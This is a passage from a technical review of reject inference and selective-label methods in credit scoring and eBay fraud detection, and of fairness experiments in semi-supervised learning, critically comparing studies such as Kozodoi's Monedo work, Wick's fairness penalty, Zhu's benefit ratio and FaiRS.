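Using outcomes for all applicants, the AUC was 0.805. Reweighting reduced accuracy most at the strictest cutoffs, where a lender would most want a correction, because a few untypical accepted applicants then receive most of the weight. The selection model is the bivariate probit, and its apparent advantage in the top row comes from using a probit instead of a logistic regression. The correction never changed the AUC by more than 0.0002 compared with an ordinary probit. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) had found a slight gain in the same sample, but it disappeared with small changes to the set-up.

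Combining the two corrections was worse still. With 20% accepted, the combined model classified 56.8% of all applicants correctly, whereas labelling everyone good would have classified 66.6% correctly. Labelling rejected applicants with a hard cutoff, which Crook and Banasik call extrapolation, lowered accuracy only from 70.2% to 69.8%. They conclude that extrapolation "appears to be both useless and harmless".

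When a fifth of applicants were accepted, a model trained on all applicants classified 73.7% correctly, 3.5 percentage points more than the accepted-only model. A correction therefore had some room to improve accuracy. But Banasik and Crook found that a better cutoff between good and bad applicants could gain the accepted-only model 2.4 of those points without any change to its coefficients, because it already ranked applicants fairly well. To choose that cutoff, the lender would have to know what share of all applicants are bad, which is much easier to learn than the outcome of each rejected applicant.

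Banasik and Crook also suspected that their models had too many variables to show a benefit. A model with 26 variables might predict rejected applicants' repayment reasonably well because its errors average out, leaving less to correct than in a simpler model. In *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, they therefore repeated the comparison with every number of variables from 4 to 26. The room for improvement did not grow as the models got smaller, and if anything it shrank. Reweighting helped the four-variable model at the strictest cutoff but generally made larger models worse. Many of these differences are under 2 percentage points and could be due to chance in a test sample of 3,222.

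In the same paper, Banasik and Crook set the cutoffs so that a 26-variable model trained on the top fifth of applicants and one trained on everyone each classified 1,076 people as bad. Only 758 people were in both groups, so each model rejected 318 people whom the other would have accepted. Yet the model trained on everyone correctly identified just 72 more bad applicants. A small change in overall accuracy can therefore go with a large change in who gets credit, which matters more to applicants than to lenders.

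All these papers use the same 12,208 applications, so their agreement is less persuasive than agreement across four separate samples would be. They also test only logistic and probit models, which can extrapolate beyond the accepted applicants. Crook and Banasik cite a more encouraging result for a method that adds new information. Ash and Meester (2002) labelled rejected applicants for business leases by how they had performed with other lenders. At every approval rate, the share they classed as bad was considerably closer to the truth than the share predicted from accepted cases alone.

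### Monedo's randomly approved loans

The strongest recent evidence comes from Monedo, which granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so the outcomes of these loans represent everyone who applied. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards on 39,579 accepted loans, of which 39% were bad, with and without adding 18,047 rejected applications. The data had 2,409 features, including bank transactions and the time an applicant took to fill in the form.

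They compared ten approaches, including ignoring the rejected applicants. The bad rate in the table is again the average over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The rank is averaged over four measures: these two, an AUC restricted to strict cutoffs, and the Brier score, which measures how close the predicted risks are to the outcomes.

| Approach | AUC | Bad rate among accepted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
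| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Heckman model, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | 0.730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
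| Labelling all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Only four methods ranked above ignoring the rejected applicants, and three of them were barely better. With parcelling, the lender would even have accepted slightly more bad loans. The three lowest-ranked methods were clearly worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. The bivariate probit performed poorly with so many noisy features, and the two-step Heckman model did better partly because it used XGBoost to predict repayment. The autoencoder, a neural network, lost too much information when it compressed the features to make accepted applicants look more like the whole population.

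Bias-aware self-learning raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points, or about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 accepted. Ordinary self-training had a bad rate of 23.9%, no better than ignoring the rejected applicants, so the improvement came from the modifications to self-training. Filtering the rejected applicants before labelling them produced the largest single reduction, to 23.1%.

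There are reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. Kozodoi and colleagues were testing their own method, and three of the five worked at Monedo at the time. An earlier version, tested on the same 1,967 loans in 2019, had raised the AUC by only 0.006. The researchers knew this result when they designed the newer version, which could make its performance on these loans look somewhat better than it would on new data.

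The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty as well. Kozodoi and colleagues report that self-learning was significantly better than every alternative on three of the four measures. Their tests use 100 results, from four training runs and 25 resamplings of the test loans, but all 100 depend on the same 1,967 borrowers. The standard error of one model's AUC on a sample that size is about 0.01. The error in the difference between two models is smaller because both score the same people, so a gain of 0.018 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a random sample from a second lender would be more convincing than more resampling of this one.

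Monedo also doesn't fit the conditions under which the simulation predicted a benefit. 39% of its accepted loans went bad, far above the 2% to 5% range where self-learning had helped most, and it accepted more than 20% of its applicants. One possible explanation for the gains at Monedo is the number of features. When Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the test with fewer features, to imitate a traditional bank, the gains were smaller, though still consistent. Monedo's loan approval was also fully automated, which makes MAR more plausible.

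### Bayesian evaluation

To decide when to stop labelling, bias-aware self-learning tests each model on accepted applicants and on rejected ones whose outcomes it draws at random from an earlier scorecard's risk estimates. The same paper calls this Bayesian evaluation and proposes it for testing any model, whether or not rejected applicants played any part in its training. If M is the measure, f the model and Hⱼ the test set with the j-th set of drawn outcomes, the estimate after J draws is

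(1/J) · [sum over draws j = 1 to J of M(f, Hⱼ)]

The method's accuracy depends on the risk estimates it takes from an earlier scorecard. In the band of 200 applicants, suppose that scorecard had put the risk of the 100 rejected applicants at 40%. The draws would add 40 defaults on average to the 15 on file, and the estimate for the band would be 55 out of 200, or 27.5%, close to the true 30%. If the scorecard had put their risk at 15%, the estimate would be 15%, the same as from accepted applicants alone.

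At Monedo, those estimates made evaluation much more accurate. Kozodoi and colleagues predicted how each scorecard would perform on the random sample and compared the predictions with the results. Tests on accepted loans typically missed the true AUC by 0.123, and Bayesian evaluation by 0.011. Bayesian evaluation also cut the typical error in the bad rate among accepted applicants from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted test loans gave an error of 3.2 points. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, gave 11.7, though Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it because it normally requires some observed result for every decision.

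The simulation shows why Bayesian evaluation should not be relied on too much. The bad rate estimated from accepted cases was about 1%, when the true rate was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still large enough to turn an expected profit into a loss. It was still better than testing on accepted cases when the researchers deliberately corrupted the old risk estimates and when staff overrode the scorecard. For accurate results, the test set must contain accepted and rejected applicants in the same proportions as the population.

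Kozodoi and colleagues consider better testing more valuable than reject inference, which they call a hard problem with modest potential. They base this partly on a profit calculation that uses loan sizes and interest rates typical of small American loans. Training with bias-aware self-learning added at most 2.07 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept added up to 5.67 points. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different decisions. They also convert the second gain into $29.27 per loan at a moderate loss rate. That cannot be right, because 5.67% of the average $375 loan is about $21.

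The general argument is more convincing than those figures. Each wrong label in the training data skews the model's predictions, but an estimate of the overall default rate can still be accurate if the individual mistakes roughly cancel out. The British data support this, since the strict lender had mainly lost the knowledge of where to put the cutoff. Neither result helps a lender whose old scores, on average, overestimate or underestimate the risk of rejected applicants.

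### The kickout measure

Kozodoi and colleagues tried in 2019 to evaluate reject inference without assigning outcomes to rejected applicants in the test set. Their kickout measure is based on which accepted applicants a corrected model would drop. The lender first uses the uncorrected model to choose a group from a held-out set of accepted loans. It then adds held-out rejected applicants to the pool and uses the corrected model to choose again at the same acceptance rate. The corrected model drops some of the first group, and the lender knows how those loans turned out.

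Let K_B and K_G be the numbers of bad and good loans that lose their places, S_B the number of bad loans in the first group, and p the share of that group that is bad. Then

kickout = (K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)) / (S_B / p)

The kickout measure is 1 if the corrected model drops every bad loan and no good ones, and −1 if it drops every good loan and no bad ones. Suppose the first group has 100 loans, 20 of them bad, and the corrected model drops 6 bad loans and 8 good ones. The kickout is then (6/0.2 − 8/0.8) / (20/0.2) = 0.2. Dropping loans at random would give about 0, because about one in five of the dropped loans would be bad.

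Kickout ignores the applicants who replace those the corrected model drops. Kozodoi and colleagues justify this by assuming that all bad loans cost the same and that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones. Under these assumptions, replacing a bad loan can't make the outcome worse and replacing a good one can't make it better, whoever the replacement is. But a corrected model could have a high kickout and still replace the dropped applicants with others who default.

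Kickout was a better guide to choosing a model than the usual test, AUC on accepted loans. The researchers ranked 28 versions of self-training by their AUC on Monedo's random sample. That ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking by kickout and essentially none (−0.0009) with the ranking by AUC on accepted loans. With only 28 versions, the true correlation with kickout could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.68, and all the versions were variants of one method tested at one lender.

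*Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, the 2026 paper on the selective labelling method CI-EX, relies on kickout. On a large real data set, CI-EX had a competitive AUC and consistently beat established methods on kickout and on a new related measure, the area under the kickout. The paper also reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and the measures specific to reject inference. Kickout tracked accuracy only loosely at Monedo, so a better kickout is weak evidence that CI-EX predicts repayment better. It is even weaker evidence that CI-EX makes lending more inclusive, because kickout contains no information on whether newly accepted applicants would repay.

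### Blocked payments at eBay

Fraud records have the same gap, and a study from November 2026 shows how hard it is to test a correction, even with millions of cases. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 2.06 million approved eBay payments and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. The labels are chargebacks (payments that the buyer's bank reversed as unauthorised), so only approved payments have them.

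They trained a program to block or pass payments by reinforcement learning, in which it learned from numerical rewards for its decisions. A language model wrote the code that calculates the rewards. The reward depends on whether the payment was fraudulent if it was originally approved, and on the risk score from eBay's newest model if it was originally blocked. For the originally blocked payments, the program earns a reward for blocking those that score above a threshold and passing those that score below it. The threshold varies by type of buyer. This is close to labelling with a hard cutoff, except that a newer model supplies the scores. The language model could also have used the older scores behind the original blocks, but its final code doesn't include them.

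Qu and colleagues tested the program on payments from April to July 2026. Their measure was precision, here the share of blocked money that was really fraudulent, at settings that caught 80%, 85% or 90% of all the money lost to fraud:

| Fraud caught, by value | Existing eBay model | Trained on approved payments only | Trained on blocked payments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
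| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Over the four months combined, using blocked payments raised precision by between 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. At the 80% setting, the program trained on both approved and blocked payments had higher precision in every month, but at the 90% setting it had lower precision in three of the four, by as much as 7.2 points in June. Qu and colleagues attribute this to timing, because at that setting the program trained only on approved payments caught most fraud after the buyer's bank had authorised the payment. More information is available by then, but eBay would prefer to act earlier.

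Because the test labels are chargebacks, these figures cover only payments that the older system let through. They do not show how many of the 3.91 million blocked payments were legitimate, or whether the new program would treat those buyers any better. During training, blocked payments were evaluated only by the newer model's score. Qu and colleagues warn against treating rewards based on this score as true labels. They note that if the older system blocked payments for reasons the newer model doesn't capture, the rewards may pass on the older system's bias.

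## Fairness experiments on benchmark data

A model that becomes more accurate on average can still become less accurate for some groups. To see how unlabelled data affect the gaps between groups, researchers have mostly used public benchmark data sets, such as census records and the passenger list of the Titanic, in which every outcome is known. They hide some of the outcomes, train a model on both the labelled and unlabelled cases, and test it on people left out of training.

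Most of these experiments hide outcomes at random, so the labelled cases are a small but representative sample. This simulates a shortage of labels, whereas a lender may have plenty of labels, but only for applicants it accepted. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) comes closer to the lender's problem by deliberately distorting the labelled data but not the unlabelled data.

### A fairness penalty on unlabelled cases

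Wick and colleagues asked whether making a classifier fairer must make it less accurate. They suspected that the trade-off seen in earlier work came from measuring accuracy against biased labels. To test this, they needed both a true and a biased label for each case, which real records don't provide.

The experiments used cases generated from a probability model in which the true label does not depend on a person's group. They also used COMPAS, which contains records on defendants in a Florida county, including whether each person reoffended within two years. The COMPAS labels were treated as correct, and biased versions were generated from them. Because reoffending rates differ between the groups in COMPAS, a second test set was made by dropping cases until the rates were equal.

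Their classifier is a logistic regression with an extra penalty. It minimises

[sum over labelled cases of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)] + η · (p̄₁ − p̄₀)²

Here p̄₁ and p̄₀ are the average predicted probabilities of a favourable outcome among the unlabelled members of each group, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a smooth version of demographic parity and can be computed without knowing the outcomes.

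The method therefore never assigns an outcome to an unlabelled person. Hand and Henley's objection that features alone give no information about outcomes still applies. The method adds an assumption that the two groups are equally likely to have a good outcome, and uses the unlabelled cases to measure how far the model's predictions depart from it.

Wick and colleagues compared this classifier with five others: an ordinary logistic regression, one with the same penalty computed on the training cases, one trained on reweighted cases, one trained on the true labels, and random guessing. They measured fairness by dividing the protected group's rate of favourable predictions by the other group's, so 1 means parity. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of cases in a class that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. They averaged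 the results over ten data sets or random splits.

When only the labels were biased, all three fairness corrections predicted the true labels more accurately than ordinary regression. Unlabelled data were not essential, since the penalty on the training cases also worked. The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate when measured against the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the version of COMPAS with unequal reoffending rates, the corrections lowered accuracy when the label bias was mild and raised it only when the bias was heavy.

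In the selection experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and lowered the chance that a training case with a favourable label belonged to the protected group. The unlabelled and test cases kept their original proportions. The ordinary regression became increasingly unfair to the protected group, while the regressions corrected with training data alone overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. With the penalty on unlabelled cases, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every level of selection bias, and the classifier was more accurate than the ordinary regression on both the true and the biased labels. Their poster about the work plots the ratios on an axis from 0.5 to 2.25, so the other classifiers' ratios were probably far from 1 in both directions.

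### Why the unlabelled sample had to be representative

Favier and colleagues later explained this result mathematically. Label bias changes the recorded outcomes but not each group's mix of features, so a model that satisfies demographic parity on the training data also satisfies it in the population. Selection bias also changes the mix of features. They prove that if selection is biased against one group's good cases and not the other's, even the correct model will generally show a gap on the selected data, so a penalty that removes this gap moves the model away from the correct one.

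An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In each group, 50 people have strong files, and 80% would repay. The other 50 have weak files, and 20% would repay. The records for group 0 are complete, but half of group 1's repayers are missing from its records.

| | Group 0: repaid / recorded | Group 1: repaid / recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 40 / 50 (80%) | 20 / 30 (67%) |
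| Weak files | 10 / 50 (20%) | 5 / 45 (11%) |
| All | 50 / 100 (50%) | 25 / 75 (33%) |

A model fitted to these records predicts that 39% of all group 1 applicants would repay, but the true figure is 50%. The correct model predicts 80% for strong files and 20% for weak ones. Its predictions for the recorded cases average 50% in group 0 and 44% in group 1, because weak files are over-represented in group 1's records. A lender checking demographic parity on its records would therefore find a gap of 6 percentage points, even though the model has no gap across all applicants.

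Suppose the lender closes the gap by multiplying the predicted odds of repayment for everyone in group 1 by a constant:

| Where the lender computes the gap | Constant | Average prediction for all of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 39% |
| Recorded cases | 2.9 | 56% |
| All applicants | 2 | 50% |

The lender overshoots when it uses only the recorded cases, as the supervised corrections did in the experiment. Using all applicants gives it the correct predictions for both kinds of file.

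Wick and colleagues applied reweighing to the training cases. This method gives each case a weight so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. In the example, it would give predictions of 75% and 16% in both groups. The gap disappears, but both groups' predictions are somewhat too low because repayers are still scarce in the records as a whole. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias if selection left the overall share of good outcomes unchanged.

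The experiments support this only partly. Wick and colleagues say reweighing overcompensates under selection bias, while Favier and colleagues read the same curves as showing that it addresses this bias. In their own simulations with a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), reweighing did worse against selection bias than their theory predicted. They are not sure why, but suspect that random forests respond less to weights.

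Multiplying a group's odds by a constant doesn't change how people in that group are ranked. As Favier and colleagues point out, a lender could make the same decisions by keeping the model unchanged and using a different threshold for each group. They add that the biased data fit many possible thresholds, so choosing between them requires outside information or an assumption. In this example, the assumption is that the groups repay at equal rates. If group 1 really repaid at 40%, the penalty would still raise its average prediction to 50%.

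One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption of a fair unlabelled sample a critical limitation, since it is not obvious how to collect one. Another noted that the simulated data set was very small. Sampling is easier for a lender than for most, because it has details of everyone who applied. It would have to compute the penalty on accepted and rejected applicants together, since the rejected alone are no more representative than the accepted. It would also need to know each applicant's group, at least during training.

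### Scarce labels and explicit fairness terms

Another line of work combines a fairness penalty with guessed outcomes. Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*, built a small network called SSFair, which minimises

α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (fairness loss) + β · (size of the network's weights)

The classification loss covers the labelled cases and any unlabelled case that the network predicts with over 99% confidence, with the prediction serving as that case's pseudo-label. A higher α gives more priority to accuracy, and β limits overfitting.

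The experiments used the Adult data set, which has 45,222 people after cleaning. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and sex is the protected feature. The training set contained 70% of the people, of whom 100, 200 or 300, chosen at random, kept their labels; the rest had their labels erased. With 100 labels, adding unlabelled people reduced the demographic parity gap and raised accuracy. At a given level of fairness, SSFair was more accurate than an earlier network with a similar penalty that used only the labelled cases. This was true for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, which extends equal opportunity to people with the unfavourable outcome. The advantage was largest with 100 labels.

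Noroozi and colleagues attribute the fairness gain to unlabelled data having no label bias. But SSFair gives the unlabelled cases pseudo-labels from a network trained on the labelled cases, so the pseudo-labels can repeat any bias in the labelled cases. A simpler explanation is that 100 people are too few to estimate a gap between men and women, so a penalty computed on thousands works better.

That explanation fits demographic parity best. The equal opportunity penalty, as they define it, counts only people whose true label is known to be favourable. Among 100 labelled people, probably only a handful are women earning over $50,000. The unlabelled cases could improve equal opportunity only indirectly, by making the classifier more accurate.

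Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, set a limit on unfairness instead of adding a penalty. Their method alternates between two steps until the results settle:

1. Fit a logistic regression or a support vector machine to all cases, using the current guesses for the unlabelled ones, subject to the fairness limit.
2. Update the guesses using the model's predictions and label propagation, which spreads labels between cases with similar features.

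For demographic parity, the limit is

| (1/K) · [sum over all K cases of (Sᵢ − S̄) · (w · xᵢ)] | ≤ c

Sᵢ is a person's group, coded 0 or 1, S̄ is its average, and w · xᵢ is the model's score. The left side is the covariance between group and score, so a small c prevents scores from being systematically higher in one group.

To explain why unlabelled data should help, Zhang and colleagues divide a model's error into three parts. Bias is the error that comes from the type of model. Variance is the error that comes from having one particular training sample and not another. Noise is the part caused by unreliable labels. The gap between groups is then

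| (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) + (N₀ − N₁) |

where B, V and N are the three parts for each group. They argue that unlabelled cases leave the bias part alone, reduce the variance part by enlarging the training set, and add to the noise part because some guessed labels are wrong. Unlabelled data therefore reduce the gap if they remove more variance than they add noise.

The argument identifies what matters, but a lender could not use it to decide in advance whether to train on unlabelled data, because measuring the added noise requires the true outcomes of the unlabelled cases. The differences between groups in bias, variance and noise can also cancel out. If one group has more bias but less variance than the other, reducing variance in both could widen the total gap. The claim that bias stays the same also depends on labelled and unlabelled cases coming from the same distribution. If the labelled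 cases are a selected sample, a model trained on them can be systematically wrong about everyone else, and adding more of its predictions to the training data won't average out the errors.

The experiments used three data sets with randomly hidden labels. The Health data cover 27,000 patients, grouped by whether they were 65 or older, and the outcome is a hospital stay. The Bank data cover 41,188 clients, also grouped by age, and the outcome is whether a client took out a term deposit. The Titanic data cover 891 passengers, grouped by gender, and the outcome is survival. Zhang and colleagues kept 4,000 labels each for Health and Bank, and 200 for the Titanic.

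At the same accuracy on the Titanic data, their method had a demographic parity gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for a similar constraint that used only labelled cases. On the Bank data, at 88.5% accuracy, the gap in error rates was about 4.5 points, compared with 6. In general, accuracy rose and the gap fell as they added unlabelled cases, until both levelled off.

The experiments also varied which cases the limit applied to. The table shows the gap between groups at the strictest setting (c = 0), with accuracy in brackets. These runs used 12,000 unlabelled cases for Health, 4,000 for Bank and 400 for the Titanic.

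| Data and measure | Limit on labelled cases | Limit on unlabelled cases | Limit on both, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, favourable predictions | 0.4 points (78.7%) | no result | 0.03 points (78.6%) |
| Titanic, favourable predictions | 1.3 points (63.3%) | 12.4 points (69.7%) | 4.0 points (64.4%) |
| Bank, error rates | 9.1 points (86.4%) | 18.5 points (84.1%) | 9.9 points (86.1%) |
| Titanic, error rates | 2.9 points (74.5%) | 40.0 points (71.4%) | 1.8 points (74.8%) |

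On the Health data, the gap was only 2.1 points with a loose limit, so there was little to correct. For the measures based on error rates, applying the limit to unlabelled cases alone failed, with a 40-point gap on the Titanic data. Zhang and colleagues explain that this limit depends on guessed labels for those cases, and the guesses change during training. The model's errors are therefore measured largely against its own guesses, and they can appear equal in both groups when they are actually very unequal.

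Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend pooling labelled and unlabelled cases for demographic parity, and using labelled cases for measures based on errors. Pooling suits a lender, because accepted and rejected applicants together make up the applicant population, but the advice on error-based measures doesn't, because a lender has labels only for accepted applicants. They name unequal distributions as a problem for future research.

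The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For the Bank data, the best accuracy in their table is 86.7%, with a gap of about 9 points. The plotted result is better on both measures, at 88.5% and 4.5 points, possibly because the plotted runs used more unlabelled clients. For the Titanic data, each split has only 200 test passengers, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Groups that gain and groups that lose

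All of these methods include an explicit fairness term. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) studied ordinary semi-supervised learning without one and found that accuracy usually improved most for the groups a model already classified well.

Semi-supervised training can benefit some groups more than others because the quality of the pseudo-labels varies by group. A model trained on a few labelled cases gives mostly correct pseudo-labels to the groups it already classifies well, and training on these further improves its accuracy for those groups. More of the pseudo-labels are wrong for groups it classifies poorly, and training on them reinforces its mistakes. Many modern methods also train a model to make the same prediction for slightly altered copies of a case. If the original prediction is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error on the copies.

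Zhu and colleagues measure a group's gain with the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled data − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with all true labels − starting accuracy)

If a group starts at 60% accuracy, reaches 70% with unlabelled data, and would reach 80% with every label known, its benefit ratio is 0.5, because unlabelled data gave it half of the possible gain. A negative ratio means that unlabelled data made the model less accurate for that group. "The Rich Get Richer: Disparate Impact of Semi-Supervised Learning" proposes that a fair method should give every group the same ratio.

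They also derive an approximate formula for it. Let N_L be the group's number of labelled cases and N its total number of cases. Let η be the share of all N cases that end up with a wrong label. Then

predicted benefit ratio = 1 − η / Δ, where Δ = √(2 log(4/δ) / N_L) − √(2 log(4/δ) / N)

Δ is the reduction in the allowance for chance error when the sample grows from N_L to N, and δ is the probability that the underlying guarantee fails. For a group with 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled cases, and with δ at 5%, Δ is about 0.27. The predicted benefit ratio is then 0.63 if 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and −0.11 if 30% are wrong.

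These numbers are only a guide, because the formula compares upper limits on the error, not the errors themselves, and assumes that the model assigns pseudo-labels only once. Zhu and colleagues note that methods that revise the labels repeatedly may do better, and that some groups with low starting accuracy did benefit in their tests.

Most tests used classes of objects or topics as the groups. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, accuracy for cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy for dogs stayed low. When the labels were fewer and unevenly spread, accuracy for dogs fell. With 150 labels, one semi-supervised method reduced accuracy for two of the ten classes, and another reduced it for four. Across image and text data sets, classes with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios.

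The test most directly relevant to people used Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not and annotated with the identities they mention. The table shows benefit ratios as percentages. The "balanced" columns show results when each group has equal weight in training.

| Comments mentioning | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labelled cases balanced | All cases balanced | All balanced, more labels |
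|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people, toxic | 25 | 28 | 29 | 13 |
| Black people, toxic | 22 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Latino people, toxic | 28 | 25 | 11 | 8 |
| White people, toxic | −10 | 34 | 41 | 24 |
| Asian people, not toxic | 27 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| Black people, not toxic | −8 | −11 | 14 | 11 |
| Latino people, not toxic | −14 | −10 | 7 | 17 |
| White people, not toxic | 29 | 4 | −7 | 20 |

Without balancing, adding unlabelled data reduced accuracy for three of the eight groups. The average understates the problem because errors shifted in opposite directions for different groups. For comments mentioning Black or Latino people, the model caught more of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. For comments mentioning white people, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

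The individual percentages are noisy. The full data contain only 282 toxic comments mentioning Latino people, so a test set of one tenth of the data would contain about 28. Dividing by the possible gain also exaggerates small changes when that gain is small. The general pattern is more credible because it recurs across several data sets and methods.

These findings are compatible with the results of Noroozi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, because a model can make favourable predictions at equal rates across groups and still be less accurate for one of them.

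Selective labels could make the unequal benefit larger, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this because they hid labels at random. In their formula, η is the error rate of the pseudo-labels multiplied by the share of cases that need them. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of one group and 20% of another, and 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in both. Then 4% of the training labels would be wrong for the mostly accepted group and 16% for the mostly rejected one. In practice the error rate would probably differ too, since the model would be trained on fewer outcomes from the mostly rejected group.

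### Balancing, more labels and corrected pseudo-labels

Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies, balancing the groups and collecting more labels. Balancing all the Jigsaw cases reduced the number of groups that lost accuracy from three to one. It also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the eight groups from 25.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.9%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the unlabelled cases is impractical, because the groups are defined partly by the missing label. Balancing also can't add information. Four of the eight groups had fewer comments than the balanced data set required, so the data set must have repeated some of their comments.

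When the number of labels rose from 200 to 1,200, average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.5% and the standard deviation fell from 29.6 to 6.9 points. No group had a negative benefit ratio with the largest labelled set, though Zhu and colleagues give its size as 800 in one place and 1,200 in another. To get more labels from a group it rarely accepts, a lender would have to grant more loans to that group's members.

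*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that many wrong pseudo-labels can outweigh a few trusted labels from a minority group. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which measures the average error of the pseudo-labels on labelled cases and subtracts it. The method adjusts its reliance on pseudo-labels during training, whereas earlier versions fixed it in advance. With selective labels, however, a lender could measure that error only on accepted applicants, and it may be quite different for rejected ones.

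Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, tested balancing on a model that classifies faces as male or female. The original model correctly classified 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women in a test set of 2,504 mostly East Asian faces. They retrained it on images from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, using pseudo-labels instead of the true labels. In the balanced version, they used equal numbers of images the model had labelled male and female.

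| Unlabelled images | Pseudo-labels balanced | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| FairFace | No | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| FairFace | Yes | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Black people only | No | 99.1% | 43.7% | 71.4% |
| Black people only | Yes | 96.7% | 52.1% | 74.4% |
| East Asian women only | No | 88.0% | 74.6% | 81.3% |
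| East Asian women only | Yes | 90.3% | 44.1% | 71.6% |

With images of Black people only and no balancing, accuracy rose for men and fell for women, which matches Zhu and colleagues' pattern. With the full FairFace collection, accuracy for women rose slightly even without balancing. Fine-tuning on FairFace's true labels had raised accuracy for women to 79.7%, so by the benefit ratio, unlabelled images gave them about 18% of the possible gain. Balancing raised this share to 92%, but it also lowered accuracy for men by 15.6 percentage points, so the gap between men and women narrowed partly because the model became worse for men.

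Balancing did serious harm when the unlabelled images showed only East Asian women, because the rule made half of the added training data images pseudo-labelled "male", all of them wrongly. A result from Dong and colleagues is harder to explain. When they used a different pseudo-labelling method and a subset of FairFace with equal numbers of men and women, the balanced version recognised only 40% of women, fewer than the original model did.

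The balancing rule suits FairFace because 53% of its images show men, close to the half that the rule assumes. For a lender, as with ordinary self-training, the right mix of good and bad pseudo-labels depends on the default rate among rejected applicants, which is unknown and may differ between groups.

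## Fairness evidence from lending records

In the benchmark experiments, researchers could measure fairness because they still had the outcomes they had hidden. With real lending records, they have had to simulate or infer the missing outcomes, or look only at the loans that lenders made.

### The least unequal of several accurate models

Two credit models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, use this fact to look for a model that is about as accurate as the lender's current one but has a smaller gap between groups. Their method, FaiRS, solves

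minimise | average predicted risk in group 1 − average predicted risk in group 0 |

subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) · loss(current model)

The loss is a model's average prediction error over all applicants, and δ is the extra error the lender will tolerate, such as 1%. Most fairness methods do the reverse, minimising error subject to a limit on the gap. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender can more easily specify an acceptable default rate than an acceptable gap in scores.

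Comparing average scores is a version of demographic parity that does not depend on the lender's cutoff. One reason to prefer such measures, given in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), is that a fairness check on the lender's decisions assesses the cutoff as well as the model. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If everyone in one group has a 20% risk, and the other group is split evenly between 5% and 35%, both groups average 20%. A lender with a cutoff at 25% would accept all of the first group and half of the second.

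The search returns a random mixture of models, and a further step reduces the mixture to at most two models. If the lender picked one of the two at random for each applicant, people with identical files could get different scores.

Unlike the gap in average scores, the loss depends on repayment outcomes, so Coston and colleagues use reject inference to estimate it. They assume that acceptance is unconfounded given the recorded features, which is equivalent to MAR, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. A model fitted to funded loans then predicts the default risk of unfunded applicants. One version of FaiRS uses predictions only for these applicants. Another also replaces the recorded outcomes of funded applicants with predictions, which reduces random variation but discards anything the prediction model missed. Neither version corrects the estimate where the lender's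 decisions violate MAR, as in the band of 200 applicants.

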